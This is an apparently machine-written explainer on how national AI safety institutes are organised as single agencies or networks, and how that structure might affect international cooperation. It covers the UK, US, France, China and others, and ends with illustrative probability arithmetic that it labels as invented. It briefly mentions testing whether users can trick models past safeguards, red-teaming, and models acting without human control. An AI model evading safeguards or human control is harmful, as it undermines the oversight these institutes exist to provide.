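# Networked and centralized national AI safety institutes in international cooperation

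## What are AI safety institutes, and what does "networked" or "centralized" mean?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that evaluates advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen governments now have or are building one. In 2025, the UK institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). France has a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), and the European Union's AI Office does this work for the EU.

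Testing AI systems is the core of a safety institute's work. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), which compares the institutes of the UK, the US and Japan, describes an evaluation as a procedure that puts an AI system through a range of tasks to learn how it behaves and what it can do. Safety evaluations focus on abilities that could do harm, such as helping someone mount a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon, or acting for long stretches without human control. Testers also check whether users can trick the model into ignoring its safeguards.

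Araujo and colleagues sorted the rest of the work into research (much of it on how to test better), standards (guidelines and protocols for industry and government) and cooperation, including with foreign counterparts. The mix varies a lot between institutes. In 2024, only the UK had published much from its own evaluations, while Japan planned to draw on tests developed by other institutes and had announced that its institute would do no research and development.

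Most institutes have no regulatory power. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) points out that an institute can find a dangerous capability and still be unable to make the company strengthen its safeguards, delay a release or submit the model for more tests. Even pre-deployment access, meaning permission to test a model before its public release, depends on the developer's consent. The EU AI Office is the exception because it enforces the EU's AI Act, in addition to running evaluations and attending the institutes' international meetings.

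This weakness is partly deliberate. Araujo and colleagues thought that staying out of regulation had spared the first institutes some political trouble. Germany decided in June 2026 to create an institute, and *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that interest groups there made a similar argument, that developers would cooperate more readily with a body that was clearly not a regulator. The drawback is that an institute can learn about an unreleased model only with the company's permission, and it may not be free to share what it learns with another government.

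### How the institutes came to have an international body

Governments planned a network of AI safety institutes before most of them had an institute. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. The statement declares a "shared ambition to develop an international network" and lists steps the signatories might take. These include, where "appropriate", sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, and exchanging evaluations or creating them jointly.

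The body itself, "the Network" from here on, began in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It had ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The list does not match the Seoul signatures. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul and did not become members; Kenya joined without having signed, and in 2025 it was still the only African member, a gap that *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes to narrow with an institute for the whole continent. The US took the first chair. In a fact sheet on the launch, NIST (2024) also announced that American, British and Singaporean experts had already led a first joint test. (NIST is the US standards agency, and US CAISI is part of it.)

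The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) names four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It describes all of this work as intentions. Members "plan to" build common testing practices, and that work "may include" joint exercises and sharing results from national evaluations "as appropriate". The statement does not bind members, set deadlines or provide for a member that stops taking part. A country also did not need a safety institute to join, since the founders described themselves as safety institutes and "government mandated offices".

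In 2025 the British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. The Network's directors met in Vancouver that July, and the Australian Department of Industry listed every member except Kenya as present. The head of the South Korean institute said in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) that the members had agreed to keep working together although their national approaches were diverging. He said they had also discussed renaming the Network but dropped the idea because some members objected. This suggests that the Network decides by something close to consensus, at least on matters of this kind.

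Despite the earlier objections, the members confirmed a new name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (UK government, 2025) describes the change as a new focus on the science of measurement and announced that Britain would become Network Coordinator. The US remained a member. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (NIST, 2026) lists the aims of US CAISI's participation as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". The 2024 mission statement also mentions driving innovation, but neither of the other two aims.

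The Network's output since then has been technical and fairly modest. In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on about automated evaluations and questions they had not settled. They met again in Seoul in July, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and finished their first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing, automatically graded tests. It excludes adversarial attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human do harm, and most of what is special to testing AI agents. These are some of the most sensitive parts of an institute's work, so the members have so far agreed on method where agreeing is easiest. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as the next subject.

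Governments still refer to the Network in higher-level meetings. In the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, nine governments and nine companies recognised that the Network can help make evaluation methods and results easier to compare. Only four of the Network's ten members signed: Canada, France, Japan and the UK.

### Two meanings of "network"

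The word "network" has two uses in this field. It can refer to the Network, which connects the institutes of different countries, or to the way a single country organizes its own institute. Some governments have put the work in one agency with its own staff, budget and head. This is a *single-agency institute*, more commonly called "centralized". Others have joined existing laboratories, regulators and universities under a common name, while each keeps its own staff and mandate. This is a *network-form institute*, or "networked".

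China has a network-form institute but is not a member of the Network. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as China's self-declared counterpart to the institutes elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* explains that CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, and that the last word of its Chinese name means "network", not "association". France is a member, and its institute, INESIA, also takes the network form, made up of four existing public bodies. The UK is a member with a single-agency institute.

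It is unclear how the structure of a country's institute affects its cooperation with others. All ten members joined the Network under the same non-binding text, so membership alone cannot explain why some test together more often or share more information than others. The way each country built its institute might explain these differences, but so might money, law, politics or the location of the AI companies, and these effects are hard to separate with about a dozen cases.

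### Where an institute falls between the two forms

Official descriptions do not settle whether an institute is networked or centralized. Japan's institute describes itself as an organisation in which 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part (J-AISI, 2026), which sounds like a network. But it also has an executive director and a secretariat inside one agency, the IPA (which promotes information technology), which sounds centralized. Four concrete questions help to classify an institute.

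Single-agency and network-form institutes differ in who employs their staff. In a single-agency institute, the testers answer to its head, who can assign them to a joint exercise with a foreign partner. In a network-form institute, they remain employees of a laboratory or regulator that has other work for them. LNE (2025), the French metrology laboratory and one of INESIA's four members, reports more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, experience that belongs to LNE and began long before INESIA existed.

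*Who holds the budget?* An institute with its own money can pay for computing time or a visiting researcher without asking a member body to give up some of its own resources. Araujo and colleagues found budget figures for some institutes in 2024 (about £100 million for the UK's, $10 million for the American one, and C$50 million for the Canadian one) but none for Japan's or for the French body of the time. A missing figure is weak evidence that the money is spread across several bodies, because some governments publish less than others.

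A decentralized institute can evidently still sign agreements with foreign institutes in its own name. AI Frontiers groups the Canadian institute with France's and China's as decentralized, yet *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement* (Khan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the Canadian and South Korean institutes had signed a memorandum of understanding. This is the usual instrument, a written statement of how agencies will cooperate that is normally not legally binding. Speaking for a country is a lesser power than signing an agreement. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* quotes CnAISDA's website, which describes the institute as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with foreign institutes, but a foreign partner cannot tell from this alone whose agreement CnAISDA would need before it promised anything.

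*Who runs the tests?* The testers are the people who query the model and score its answers, even if another organization's logo is on the report. Germany's institute is currently a clear example. Pralle and colleagues describe it as a "virtual institution" that draws on two existing agencies, in which the Federal Office for Information Security would cover security and the Federal Network Agency would cover safety. The Federal Network Agency regulates telecoms and energy, and its name is unrelated to either sense of "network" above.

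An institute is a single agency if all four answers are "the institute itself" and a network if all four are its member bodies. The answers are mixed for several institutes, so the two forms are better thought of as ends of a scale. An institute can also move along this scale. Germany has not settled on a permanent legal form for its institute, and Pralle and colleagues raise the possibility of a limited company owned by the federal government. Such a company could employ its own people and would move the institute much closer to the single-agency end.

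An institute can be a single agency without being independent. UK AISI is part of a government department, and US CAISI is part of NIST, which belongs to the Department of Commerce. A minister can redirect either of them, as the US Commerce Secretary did in 2025 when he gave the American institute a new name and mission.

### Three things to compare

If an institute's structure affects international cooperation, the effect should show in what institutes do together, what information they share, and whether their partners can rely on them.

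A *joint evaluation* is a test of AI models that institutes from two or more countries design, run or analyse together. Institutes that test the same model separately and then swap reports are only sharing information. In a 2024 agreement quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the British and American institutes said they intended to carry out at least one joint exercise "on a publicly accessible model". Such a test doesn't need the developer's permission. A joint test of an unreleased model is much harder to arrange, because the developer has to agree to testing by two governments at once.

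Comparing institutes by their number of joint tests is difficult because factors other than structure can also affect that number. Araujo and colleagues expected the UK and the US to develop most of the tests, and the EU and Canada to rely on partnership with them. They based this on funding, talent and access to the leading AI companies, and did not mention structure. The two best-placed countries had also built single agencies, so a simple count of joint tests would favour that form even if it had no effect.

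*Information sharing* ranges from publishing testing methods, to exchanging the results of national evaluations, to passing on warnings about a particular model or confidential material from its developer. The further along this range the information falls, the more an agency needs permission from the company or under its own country's law. Lawyers call a provision that lets an agency pass confidential information to a foreign counterpart a *legal gateway*. The members have not agreed how much to share. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) lists what evaluators should share and what they should withhold as an unresolved question, because openness about methods can help others reproduce a dangerous capability.

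A *credible commitment* is a promise that others have reason to expect the promiser to keep even when doing so goes against its interests. Suppose an institute has promised to warn its foreign partners of serious findings, then discovers a dangerous ability in a domestic company's model. If it warns them, it could lose access to the company's next model. Wählisch notes that an institute that criticises a provider too forcefully may put future cooperation at risk. The Network's mission statement would not require the institute to give the warning, so its partners would have to judge whether it would do so from other things, such as whether it can decide alone or needs approval from a *veto point*, a body that can stop the decision by refusing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap*, which is about the planned talks on AI safety between the US and China, calls for institutions on both sides that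 can "speak with enough authority to sustain agreement". In 2026, neither the US nor China had an institution clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models.

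## How are the existing institutes built?

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) classifies the British and American institutes as single agencies and the Canadian, French, Indian and Chinese ones as networks. This classification mostly fits the answers to the four questions about staff, budget, signing and testing. The American row below describes US CAISI up to June 2026, when the government began to spread model testing across several agencies.

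| Institute | Legal home | Staff and budget | Who signs or speaks abroad | Who runs tests | In the Network? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Directorate of the science and technology ministry | Own staff, over 100 in 2025; extra £120m announced in October 2026 | Ministers or the institute | The institute | Yes | Single agency |
| US CAISI (to June 2026) | Part of NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Own staff; $10m for 2024/25 | Commerce Secretary or the institute | The institute; Energy Department for nuclear risks | Yes | Single agency, with partners |
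| EU AI Office | Part of a European Commission department | Own staff; €46.5m to set up | The Commission | The office | Yes | Single agency, also a regulator |
| South Korea | Part of ETRI, a state research institute | Own staff within ETRI | The institute | The institute | Yes | Single agency |
| Singapore | University research centre backed by a government agency | The centre's staff; S$50m to set up in 2022 | Ministers | The centre and partners | Yes | Closer to single agency |
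| Japan | Secretariat in the agency IPA | Secretariat staff; budget unclear in 2024 | The institute | The secretariat and partners | Yes | Mixed |
| France (INESIA) | Two government departments steer it | Members' staff; budget unclear in 2024 | INESIA | The four members | Yes | Network |
| Canada | Industry ministry | Ministry and partner staff; C$50m over five years | The institute | Partner bodies | Yes | Network, with its own budget |
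| India | Programme of the IT ministry | Partners' staff | The ministry | Partner bodies | No | Network |
| China (CnAISDA) | Unclear; reportedly under the state planning commission | No staff or budget of its own in 2025 | CnAISDA, alongside ministries | Some members | No | Network |
| Australia | Industry department | No institute when it joined | The department | None when it joined | Yes | Undecided in 2024 |
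| Kenya | No institute | None | A government office | None | Yes | None |

The budget figures come from different years and cover different periods, so they give only a rough sense of scale. Of the four questions, who signs international agreements is the least useful for telling the forms apart. Ministers signed the 2024 agreements between Britain and the United States and between Britain and Singapore, although all three countries had an institute by then. In 2026 the Canadian and South Korean institutes, only one of which is a network, signed an agreement themselves. An institute's power to sign probably depends on how much its government lets any agency do abroad.

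### The single agencies

UK AISI fits the single-agency form best. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a smaller team that the government had assembled earlier in 2023. According to CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from a Brussels think tank, the institute was meant to work as a "startup within government", with flexible hiring and management that drew on lessons from the Covid pandemic. Within 81 days, the team had published a progress report and hired people with more than 50 years of combined technical experience at leading AI companies. Some developers told CFG that they chose to work with the British more because their work was the best than because they were first, though CFG offers this only as anecdotal evidence.

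UK AISI received about £100 million in initial funding. CFG reported a promise to keep its annual funding at the 2024/25 level until 2030, while Singer and colleagues put the budget at £50 million a year. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The same package funds a separate AI Biosecurity Lab (£100 million) and a £70 million centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Both new bodies will use AI to counter threats, so UK AISI remains responsible for testing AI models.

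UK AISI calls itself a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham's government decided in 2026 to disband, moving its work to a larger department for business, innovation, science and trade. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected the new department to need 12 months to get going, which he called "an eternity in AI", and asked for assurances that UK AISI could keep up its momentum. On 30 November 2026, the institute's web page for de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, written by its two directors, still placed it in the old department. A single agency can evidently keep its staff when its parent department is disbanded, which probably matters more to a foreign partner than the name of the ministry.

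UK AISI has also had unusually direct access to the top of government. Jade Leung was its chief technology officer while also serving as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's structure does not guarantee such access, which depended on one person holding both jobs.

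US CAISI is a unit of NIST, a standards agency, and its $10 million for 2024/25 came through NIST's budget, which Congress sets each year. That is about a seventh of the roughly $68 million a year that Singer and colleagues give for the British institute. CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The founding director resigned shortly after the change of president in 2025. In April 2026 the White House pushed out a new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at the AI company Anthropic, according to Asia Society. The Commerce Department then turned to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science.

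Before June 2026, the American institute already shared the work of testing models with other agencies. It had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, and Asia Society considers it the government's largest pool of expertise in evaluating frontier models. But the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories had been assessing Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, in a top-secret setting, since April 2024. In November 2024 the institute launched and led TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a task force that brought in experts from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. The newsletter article *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that in May 2026 NIST announced a multi-agency task force to assess models for national-security risks before release, and that leading American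 companies agreed to submit theirs. The article calls the task force new, although the description fits TRAINS.

The United States had a single agency with a small network attached. The institute employed its own testers and dealt with the companies, but it relied on other departments for weapons expertise and access to classified information. This arrangement may be almost unavoidable for nuclear risks, since a civilian standards agency has no reason to hold classified weapons data.

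#### The two renamings of 2025

Britain and the United States both renamed their institutes in 2025 without changing their structure. Kyle (2025), then the British technology secretary, told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that "security" better described the British institute's focus on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A safety institute would have studied most of these anyway.

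The American institute changed in June, after months of doubt about whether it would survive. The Trump administration had cancelled the previous president's executive order on AI in January, and in February Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the institute's name but, in Singer and colleagues' judgement, kept many of its core functions. Under its new mission, US CAISI became the industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing. It was also to represent American interests abroad and guard against foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome. A foreign partner was therefore dealing with the same office and the same sort of testers, but the office now had orders to push back on some of that partner's laws.

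#### The EU, Singapore and South Korea

The EU AI Office is a single agency with its own staff and head, inside the Commission department for digital policy. The Commission moved €46.5 million from existing budgets to start it. CFG argued that it was not really a safety institute. The office already had its remit under the AI Act when the Commission also asked it to represent the EU among the institutes. More than 104 days after its launch, it had neither a head of its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist, whereas the US institute had hired the well-known safety researcher Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety after 74 days. CFG proposed leaving enforcement with the office and giving risk assessment to a new body, perhaps a research centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. These observations date from 2024, and the office has had two years to hire since then, but they show that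 a single agency can be slow to get started.

Singapore took a similar path and moved faster. The government made the Digital Trust Centre its safety institute. The centre, based at Nanyang Technological University, had started with a S$50 million grant in 2022. CFG lists two parent bodies, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority and a foundation for AI testing tools. By 2024, Singapore had red-teamed a frontier model, deliberately attacking it to find its weaknesses. Singapore is nearer the single-agency end because the staff belong to one centre, but that centre predates the institute and its public money comes from elsewhere.

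South Korea placed its institute inside ETRI, a large state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Like US CAISI within NIST, it is a unit with its own head and mission inside a larger technical organisation. It represents itself abroad, as in its agreement with the Canadian institute.

CFG distinguished institutes that governments built from scratch, such as Britain's, from those that grew out of an existing body, such as the EU's and Singapore's. It suggested that new bodies may gain flexibility and speed, and that older ones may benefit from established processes and expertise. This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between single agencies and networks, because nearly every networked institute consists of older bodies. If networks turn out to be slow partners, the cause could be their spread-out structure or the habits their member bodies formed while doing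 other work.

### Japan, Australia and Kenya

Japan's institute falls between the centralized and networked models, with one secretariat and many participating ministries. Foreign institutes can contact a single office, but that office works with the ministries. CFG listed the institute's work as designing evaluations, researching possible standards and coordinating internationally. Most of this depends more on agreement among ministries than on a large team of testers, so a small secretariat backed by many departments suits it.

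Australia and Kenya joined the Network without having an institute. Australia's industry department took the country's seat, and in November 2025 the government announced an institute that would begin work in 2026. Kenya takes part through a government office.

Only eight of the Network's ten members had a body that could be called networked or centralized. Five of the eight are single agencies or close to it (Britain, the United States, the EU, South Korea and Singapore), two are networks (France and Canada), and Japan is mixed. Any claim that one form cooperates better inside the Network therefore rests on only two networked examples.

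### France, Canada and India

France built its network in two steps. In July 2024 it had an AI evaluation centre with two partners, the national computer-science institute Inria and the metrology laboratory LNE. On 31 January 2025 the government inaugurated INESIA, which kept both partners and added ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and PEReN, a government office of digital experts that supports regulators. According to LNE, INESIA has three missions: evaluating models' reliability and performance, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. The four members cover these missions between them, and each already had relevant expertise.

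Two departments steer INESIA together. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security works for the Prime Minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise is the economy ministry's industry department. France 2030, a state investment programme, supports INESIA, and LNE presented this support as a way to give structure to French research on AI assessment. A foreign partner that wants something sensitive from INESIA may therefore need the agreement of a security department, an industry department and whichever member holds the data. These bodies could well disagree, for instance over whether to publish a weakness in a French company's model.

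The Canadian institute is a network with its own budget of C$50 million over five years from 2024, which CFG called modest but stable. It is based in the federal industry ministry, and two other organisations run much of the research: the National Research Council, a federal body, and CIFAR, a research charity that funds academics. Its funding resembles that of a single agency, and the five-year allocation is easier to plan around than the American institute's annual one.

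India chose what its government calls a hub-and-spoke model. A central office under the IT ministry's AI programme coordinates, and universities and other research bodies do the technical work. India announced it in January 2025, the same month France announced INESIA. Singer and colleagues noticed that neither announcement mentioned that advanced AI systems might be hard to keep under control. The newer networks differ from the British and American agencies in subject as well as structure, which makes it harder to draw conclusions from comparing them. A joint test of a model's ability to act without human control is less likely with an institute that has shown little interest in the question, however that institute is organised.

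### China's CnAISDA

China's institute is the purest example of the network form, and researchers know more about its origins than about those of most other institutes. The idea came from a small group of Chinese scientists and policy experts who were already active in international discussions of AI risk. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists spoke warmly of a Chinese safety institute. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* adds a more tactical motive. The Biden administration was preparing the Network's first meeting, and foreign contacts told China that it would need an institute even to be considered for an invitation.

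Several organisations then tried to become that institute. New bodies appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. Sheehan heard that different parts of the bureaucracy competed to own it, and that officials eventually settled on an association of existing organisations. Singer and colleagues similarly explain that a coalition spared the government from having to "pick winners" and let the Communist Party decide later how to regulate.

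This account is plausible and rests on dozens of interviews, but its two sources are not independent, because Sheehan gave feedback on the earlier paper. He also warns that outsiders find these turf wars very hard to understand and that parts of his analysis are informed speculation. If this explanation is right, China's network form is a way of settling a domestic rivalry rather than a choice about how best to work with other countries.

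#### Eight members and one centre

CnAISDA has eight founding members. Two are universities, Tsinghua and Peking. Four are research organisations: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two, CAICT and CCID, are research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. DigiChina found these eight names on the website in February 2025. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), Tsinghua I-AIIG's account of a July 2026 event, lists the same eight. Neither list includes the safety institutes that Beijing and Shanghai launched in 2024.

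Unlike the other members, CCID has little record in AI. Its usual work includes research for the government and running industry associations, such as the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues guess that it may provide administrative support, as it does for those associations, or may speak for industrial development among members who mostly worry about safety. The second guess fits the body's Chinese name, which puts "development" before "safety".

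Tsinghua University is at the centre. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are both there, and so are several of its best-known figures, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. The July 2026 event followed the same pattern. Three of its four co-hosts were Tsinghua units, and three of the four speakers whom Tsinghua I-AIIG names came from the university. (I-AIIG is itself one of the co-hosts, so it had some reason to put its colleagues first.)

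No director had emerged when CnAISDA started. Its website named ten experts without giving their roles and did not mention its most visible spokesperson, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Singer and colleagues thought the Tsinghua figures might one day form a secretariat. In practice, a foreign institute that contacts CnAISDA reaches Tsinghua and has to guess how far the other seven members support the reply.

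#### No staff, no budget, no tests of its own

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had dedicated staff, research teams or a separate budget. Later that year they wrote in AI Frontiers that this was still the case, and that CnAISDA had no website in Chinese. The accounts from 2026 describe no new capacity. Asia Society notes that the network itself does not test models, and Sheehan thought it unclear whether the network has any power beyond that of its members.

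CnAISDA's place in the state is also uncertain. It is not formally part of the government, but an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the powerful state planning body, has publicly confirmed that the government backs it, and Sheehan and others were told that it comes under the NDRC. The NDRC would be a strong patron because it has an informal role in coordinating AI policy between ministries, but its support would not be the same as a budget.

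The members do the testing. CAICT has run an AI safety benchmark since April 2024, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the newest round, which covers coding models, AI agents and AI in smartphones. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. The testers used Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, so Chinese and British researchers share some tools even though China does not belong to the Network. At the July 2026 event, Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated evaluation.

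China's compulsory tests take place outside CnAISDA. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, requires companies to register models and have them tested before release. Its main concern has been political content, but Sheehan reports that over the past two years it has also paid attention to cyberattacks, AI agents and psychological harm. Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative* reports that in May 2026 the national computer emergency response team, also outside CnAISDA, announced a testing programme for AI and cybersecurity under the guidance of several agencies. CnAISDA therefore brings together much of China's research on frontier risks but not the bodies that can make a company submit its model. The British and American institutes also depend on companies' consent, but their testers work for the institutes.

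#### A voice abroad

CnAISDA focuses mainly on international engagement. It launched alongside the Paris summit with an English-language website. In July 2025, it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. More than 70 people attended its July 2026 dialogue, including members of delegations from the United Kingdom, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India.

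But CnAISDA is one of several bodies that speak for China on AI. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, addressed the plenary for China at the AI summit in India in February 2026, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a planned world AI organisation under Chinese leadership would replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

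That organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, was founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with members including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). CnAISDA held its dialogue two days later and still described itself as representing China. The two may end up with different jobs, one for governments and one for researchers, but it is too early to tell.

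Legal restrictions on one member can also affect the coalition's work. In March 2025 the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing does not forbid ordinary conversation, but AI Frontiers expected it to discourage contact because its limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI. An American institute that wanted to work with CnAISDA would have to consider which members were taking part, whereas at a single agency the same restrictions would apply to all staff.

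The first real pressure on China to consolidate its network may come from abroad. In May 2026, China and the United States agreed to begin a government dialogue on AI. Asia Society thought the dialogue might force China to concentrate frontier testing in a few CnAISDA members with more authority. It hoped for this change because counterparts are hard to name when one side has an agency and the other has a coalition.

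### Form and membership of the Network

France, Canada, India and China all have networked institutes, but only France and Canada belong to the international Network, so the form of an institute cannot explain membership. Membership seems more closely tied to the Seoul statement, which nine of the Network's ten members signed in May 2024, when most countries had no institute yet. India and China did not sign it. France was a founding member of the Network in November 2024, two months before its institute, INESIA, existed, so the other members accepted France without knowing what form its institute would take.

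The reason for China's absence is less clear. DigiChina collected observers' guesses from early 2025: the Chinese bureaucracy had been too slow, the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. The first guess now looks weak, because China has had an institute since February 2025 and is still not a member. Rivalry with the United States is the more likely obstacle, and a single Chinese agency would have faced it too.

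Some members have worked with Chinese bodies anyway. Singer and colleagues note that UK AISI had approached Chinese organisations and that Singapore had done red-teaming with BAAI, one member of the coalition.

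## Why would a body's structure matter for cooperation abroad?

Structure did not decide which countries joined the Network, but it could still affect how well their institutes work together. Political scientists and organisation theorists give reasons to expect an effect, some favouring networked institutes and others centralized ones. Their work was about trade deals, legislatures and community health services, so it offers predictions about AI safety institutes but no evidence about them.

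The main arguments for a single agency are convenience and responsibility. A foreign institute that wants to run a joint test knows whom to call, and one person can commit staff and money and answer for the result. With a networked institute, the partner may have to find out which member has the right people and whether that member will release them.

A network like France's starts with the expertise of working laboratories that a new agency could not build in a year. If a government closes one member of a network, or a foreign government sanctions it, the others can carry on. Including every candidate, as in China, also avoids a fight over which body becomes the national institute, though the rivalry may continue inside it.

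Simple arithmetic gives a sense of how much these advantages could matter. The probabilities below are invented, so only the pattern in the results is meaningful.

### The cost of many contacts

If ten countries have one contact each, every contact has nine foreign counterparts, which makes 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2, since 10 × 9 counts each pair twice). If each country instead has four bodies that deal with other countries separately, each pair of countries has 4 × 4 = 16 possible links, for a total of 45 × 16 = 720. Each body then has 36 foreign counterparts to keep track of.

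Nobody would maintain all 720 links, because cybersecurity agencies would mostly talk to other cybersecurity agencies. The Network is also far from this extreme, since only France and Canada have clearly networked institutes. If two countries had four uncoordinated bodies each and the other eight had one contact each, there would be 108 links. That is still more than double the 45 needed if every country had one contact, and each of the eight would have 15 foreign counterparts instead of nine. A country that doesn't coordinate its own bodies therefore leaves some of that work to its partners.

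A hub removes most of the problem. If one of the four bodies in each country speaks for the other three, the ten countries need 45 links between them and 30 within them, or 75 in total.

Provan and Kenis, in *Modes of Network Governance*, distinguish networks that all the members run together from those run by a hub, which is either one leading member or a separate administrative office. They expect shared control to work best with fewer than six to eight organisations, because members of larger groups either neglect the network's problems or spend too much time coordinating. By this reasoning, INESIA, with four members, could manage without a hub, while CnAISDA, with eight, probably needs one. But the range comes from research on small groups, and Provan and Kenis do not claim that any particular number is correct.

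Provan and Kenis expect a leading member, or hub, to make a network more efficient and easier for outsiders to recognise, but also to weaken the other members' commitment as the leader's needs take priority. A foreign institute might then get quick answers from the hub but little from the other members. A later review, *Modes of network governance revisited*, found that researchers have widely adopted the theory but that it needs more development and testing.

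### When everyone must agree, and when one is enough

Suppose an institute needs approval from five bodies to send a foreign partner an unpublished test result. If each body has a 90% chance of approving, independently of the others, the chance that all five approve is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To match the 90% chance of a single decision-maker, each of the five would have to approve about 98% of the time.

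Real bodies do not decide independently. If all five follow the same minister's instructions, they approve or refuse together, and the chance of approval is 90% again. If the minister decides half of the cases for everyone and leaves the rest to the members, it is about 75%. Members may also tend to refuse different requests. For example, a security agency may object to the disclosures that a research laboratory favours. If no two bodies ever refuse the same request, the chance of approval falls to 50%. Members from very different fields are the network's main attraction, but they are probably also the most likely to disagree in this way.

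The decision rule can matter more than the number of bodies. If a hub has the power to decide for the members, the chance of approval returns to 90%. If three votes out of five are enough, it rises to 99%, higher than for a single agency. If all five must approve but each body that refuses reconsiders once, with the same 90% chance of approving, all five end up approving 95% of the time. Reconsidering takes time, though, and an institute testing a model shortly before its release may have only days.

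A single agency can also be prevented from disclosing information, since its lawyers, its minister and the developer that provided the model may each be able to stop it. A networked institute usually faces the same obstacles, plus a few more vetoes.

A network is, however, more likely than a single body to have the expertise a partner needs. Suppose a partner needs someone who can test whether a model would help to make a chemical weapon, and each of five bodies independently has that skill with probability 0.5. The chance that none has it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the network can help about 97% of the time and a single body only half the time. If the five bodies hire from the same few university departments, they will tend to have the same gaps, and the network's chance falls towards 50%.

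This comparison overstates the network's advantage, because a government could give one agency the combined budget of all five bodies and let it hire the experts. The advantage should be largest for expertise that an agency cannot hire quickly, such as knowledge of classified weapons data. Even the American institute relied on another department for that knowledge.

Most real requests need both skill and permission. A five-member network succeeds about 95% of the time if any member with the skill can decide for itself whether to help, but 57% of the time (0.97 × 0.59) if all five must consent first. A single agency with the same odds, a 50% chance of having the skill and a 90% chance of permission, succeeds 45% of the time. It does better than the network that needs unanimity once its chance of having the skill passes about 64%, which a well-funded agency could probably manage.

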